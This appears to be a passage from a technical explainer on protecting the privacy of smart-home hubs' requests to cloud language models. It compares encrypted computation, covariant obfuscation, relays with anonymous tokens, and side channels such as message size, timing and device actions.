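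Encrypted computation is improving quickly, and Anderson and colleagues may have been too pessimistic in 2025 when they ruled out practical use for the foreseeable future. But home control has less need for it, because HomeLLaMA already runs an 8-billion-parameter model in the home and replies in seconds without sending the prompt anywhere. Encrypted computation would be worth the trouble only for models too large to run at home, which are also the hardest to run under encryption.

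### Disguising the prompt and the model together

Lin and colleagues' covariant obfuscation is much faster but offers a weaker guarantee. Adding noise to a prompt usually spoils the answer, so they change the model to match the disguised prompt. For example, if a model multiplies an input of 4 by a weight of 3, the client can double the input and halve the weight. The server then calculates 8 × 1.5 and still gets 12, without seeing either original number.

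Their system, AloePri, does this for a whole language model. The client picks a secret reordering of the model's vocabulary, so that the code for "lock" might become the code for "banana", and rearranges the model's tables to match. It also applies noise and secret matrices to the rest of the model to make the reordering hard to recover. The server runs the altered model like any other, and the client translates the reply back. The method has to satisfy this condition:

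E[d(f̃(φ_X(x), φ_Θ(θ)), φ_Y(f(x, θ)))] ≤ e

Here x is the prompt, θ is the model's parameters, and f(x, θ) is the normal answer. The φ functions disguise the prompt, the parameters and the answer, f̃ is the calculation on the disguised data, and d measures the distance between two answers. On average, the server's answer must be within a small error e of the disguised normal answer.

In tests on a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, AloePri reduced accuracy by 0% to 3.5% and ran about as fast as the unprotected model. Several published attacks recovered less than 5% of the tokens, even assuming an honest-but-curious server operator who knows how the method works. Earlier methods that disguise only the prompt reduced accuracy by more than 30%, and attackers still recovered more than half of the tokens.

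A home assistant would be a difficult case for this method. A hub sends almost the same device list with every request, so the same disguised tokens would arrive in the same order each time. A provider that knew the format of Home Assistant's prompt could match the standard instructions to their disguised versions and learn what many of the tokens stand for. Lin and colleagues considered how often tokens appear, but a repeated, mostly public prompt gives an attacker much more information.

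The client also has to obtain the model's parameters and transform them before first use. This rules out models like Claude or GPT, whose makers don't release the parameters, and makes a 671-billion-parameter model impractical for a household. Each secret reordering needs its own copy of the model, and a copy of that size takes about 671 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter, which a bank could justify but a family couldn't. Because only one client would use that copy, the provider would know whose requests it received.

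### Hiding who is asking

A relay passes a request on so that the provider sees the relay's network address and not the household's. But a company also wants to limit how many requests each customer makes, and normally does this through an account. Anonymous tokens let it do so without learning which customer sent a request. In Private AI Compute, according to Anderson and colleagues, the process has four steps:

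1. The phone proves to one of Google's servers that it is a genuine device, and sends it a disguised token.
2. The server checks that the phone hasn't asked for too many tokens, and signs the disguised token.
3. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original token, and shows this to a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly.
4. The relay passes the phone's encrypted request to Google without its network address.

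Here is an example of the signature method, blind RSA, with small numbers. Google's public key is 33 and 3, and its secret number is 7. The phone's token is 5. The phone picks a random number, 2, and sends 5 × 2³ mod 33 = 7. Google signs this by calculating 7⁷ mod 33 = 28. The phone divides by its random number and gets 14. Anyone can check the signature by calculating 14³ mod 33 = 5, which matches the token.

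Google's signing server saw 7 and 28, and the relay later sees 5 and 14. For every disguised token that Google has signed, there is some random number that would connect it with 5, so the numbers don't show which phone the token came from. The phone repeats the process for each new prompt, so Google can't use tokens to link two prompts.

The relay knows the phone's address but can't read the request, and the server that handles the request doesn't know the address. If Google and the relay company combined their records, they could link the request to the address. Their contract forbids this, and an honest-but-curious company would comply, but Anderson and colleagues point out that a court could order both to cooperate.

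Relays and tokens protect less when the provider can read the request. The device names and script descriptions in a home hub's prompt would still let the provider link one night's request to the next. Even without distinctive device names, a household could be recognized by its habits, such as an identically worded request at 5:15 every weekday. Relays are therefore most useful together with protected hardware. A hub owner who calls OpenAI or Anthropic through a relay gains even less, because each request still includes the owner's API key.

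### The time, the action and the second route

The table shows what a provider could learn from the bedtime request under each protection used on its own.

| Protection | Can the provider read the request? | Does it know who sent it? | Does it see the time and size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | No, unless someone breaks the hardware | Yes | Yes |
| Homomorphic encryption | No | Yes | Yes |
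| Computation split between companies | No, unless they collude | Yes | Yes |
| Covariant obfuscation | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| Relay and anonymous tokens | Yes | Not from the connection, but perhaps from the text | Yes |

The size of an encrypted message can reveal information about its contents. Anderson and colleagues found that Private AI Compute didn't pad its messages, so an observer could tell how long the original text was. If a hub sent its device states without padding, "unlocked" would make the message two letters longer than "locked". Changes in other device states would often hide the difference, but not in a home where little else had changed. Padding every message to a standard length would solve this but require sending some extra data.

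Timing is harder to hide. A relay that can't decrypt requests can still record that a home's network address sends one at 22:40 and another at 6:30 every day. Anderson and colleagues describe how someone on Google's side could match the time a phone obtains a token with the time an anonymous request arrives. This would work best on a service with little traffic, or against a person with unusual habits, such as always sending two requests together. Google replied that its large number of users makes such matching difficult. Anderson and colleagues still rated timing as the most prominent privacy risk in the system, because a single insider could attempt the matching and would be unlikely to be caught.

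The action that follows a command can also reveal it. If Siri locks the front door through the lock maker's cloud, the maker receives the command in readable form, no matter how well Apple protected the request. If the owner has also linked the lock to Alexa, Amazon's rules call for a report of the change within three seconds. Amazon would then know that the door locked at 22:40, even though it never received the words "I'm off to bed".

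For a platform assistant, this second route carries much of the sensitive data. If Google moved Gemini for Home to Private AI Compute, it would protect what people say about an illness or a family quarrel. But Google would still receive thermostat adjustments and motion readings through its ordinary device service, under the customer's name. To protect those, it would have to send device data only to protected servers or keep the data in the home.

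When a hub controls its devices over the home network, commands and device states leave the home only through calls to the language model, so the hub's owner has the most to gain from a protected model in the cloud. However, the companies whose models hubs usually call provide those models through ordinary interfaces, which give the companies a readable copy of every prompt.
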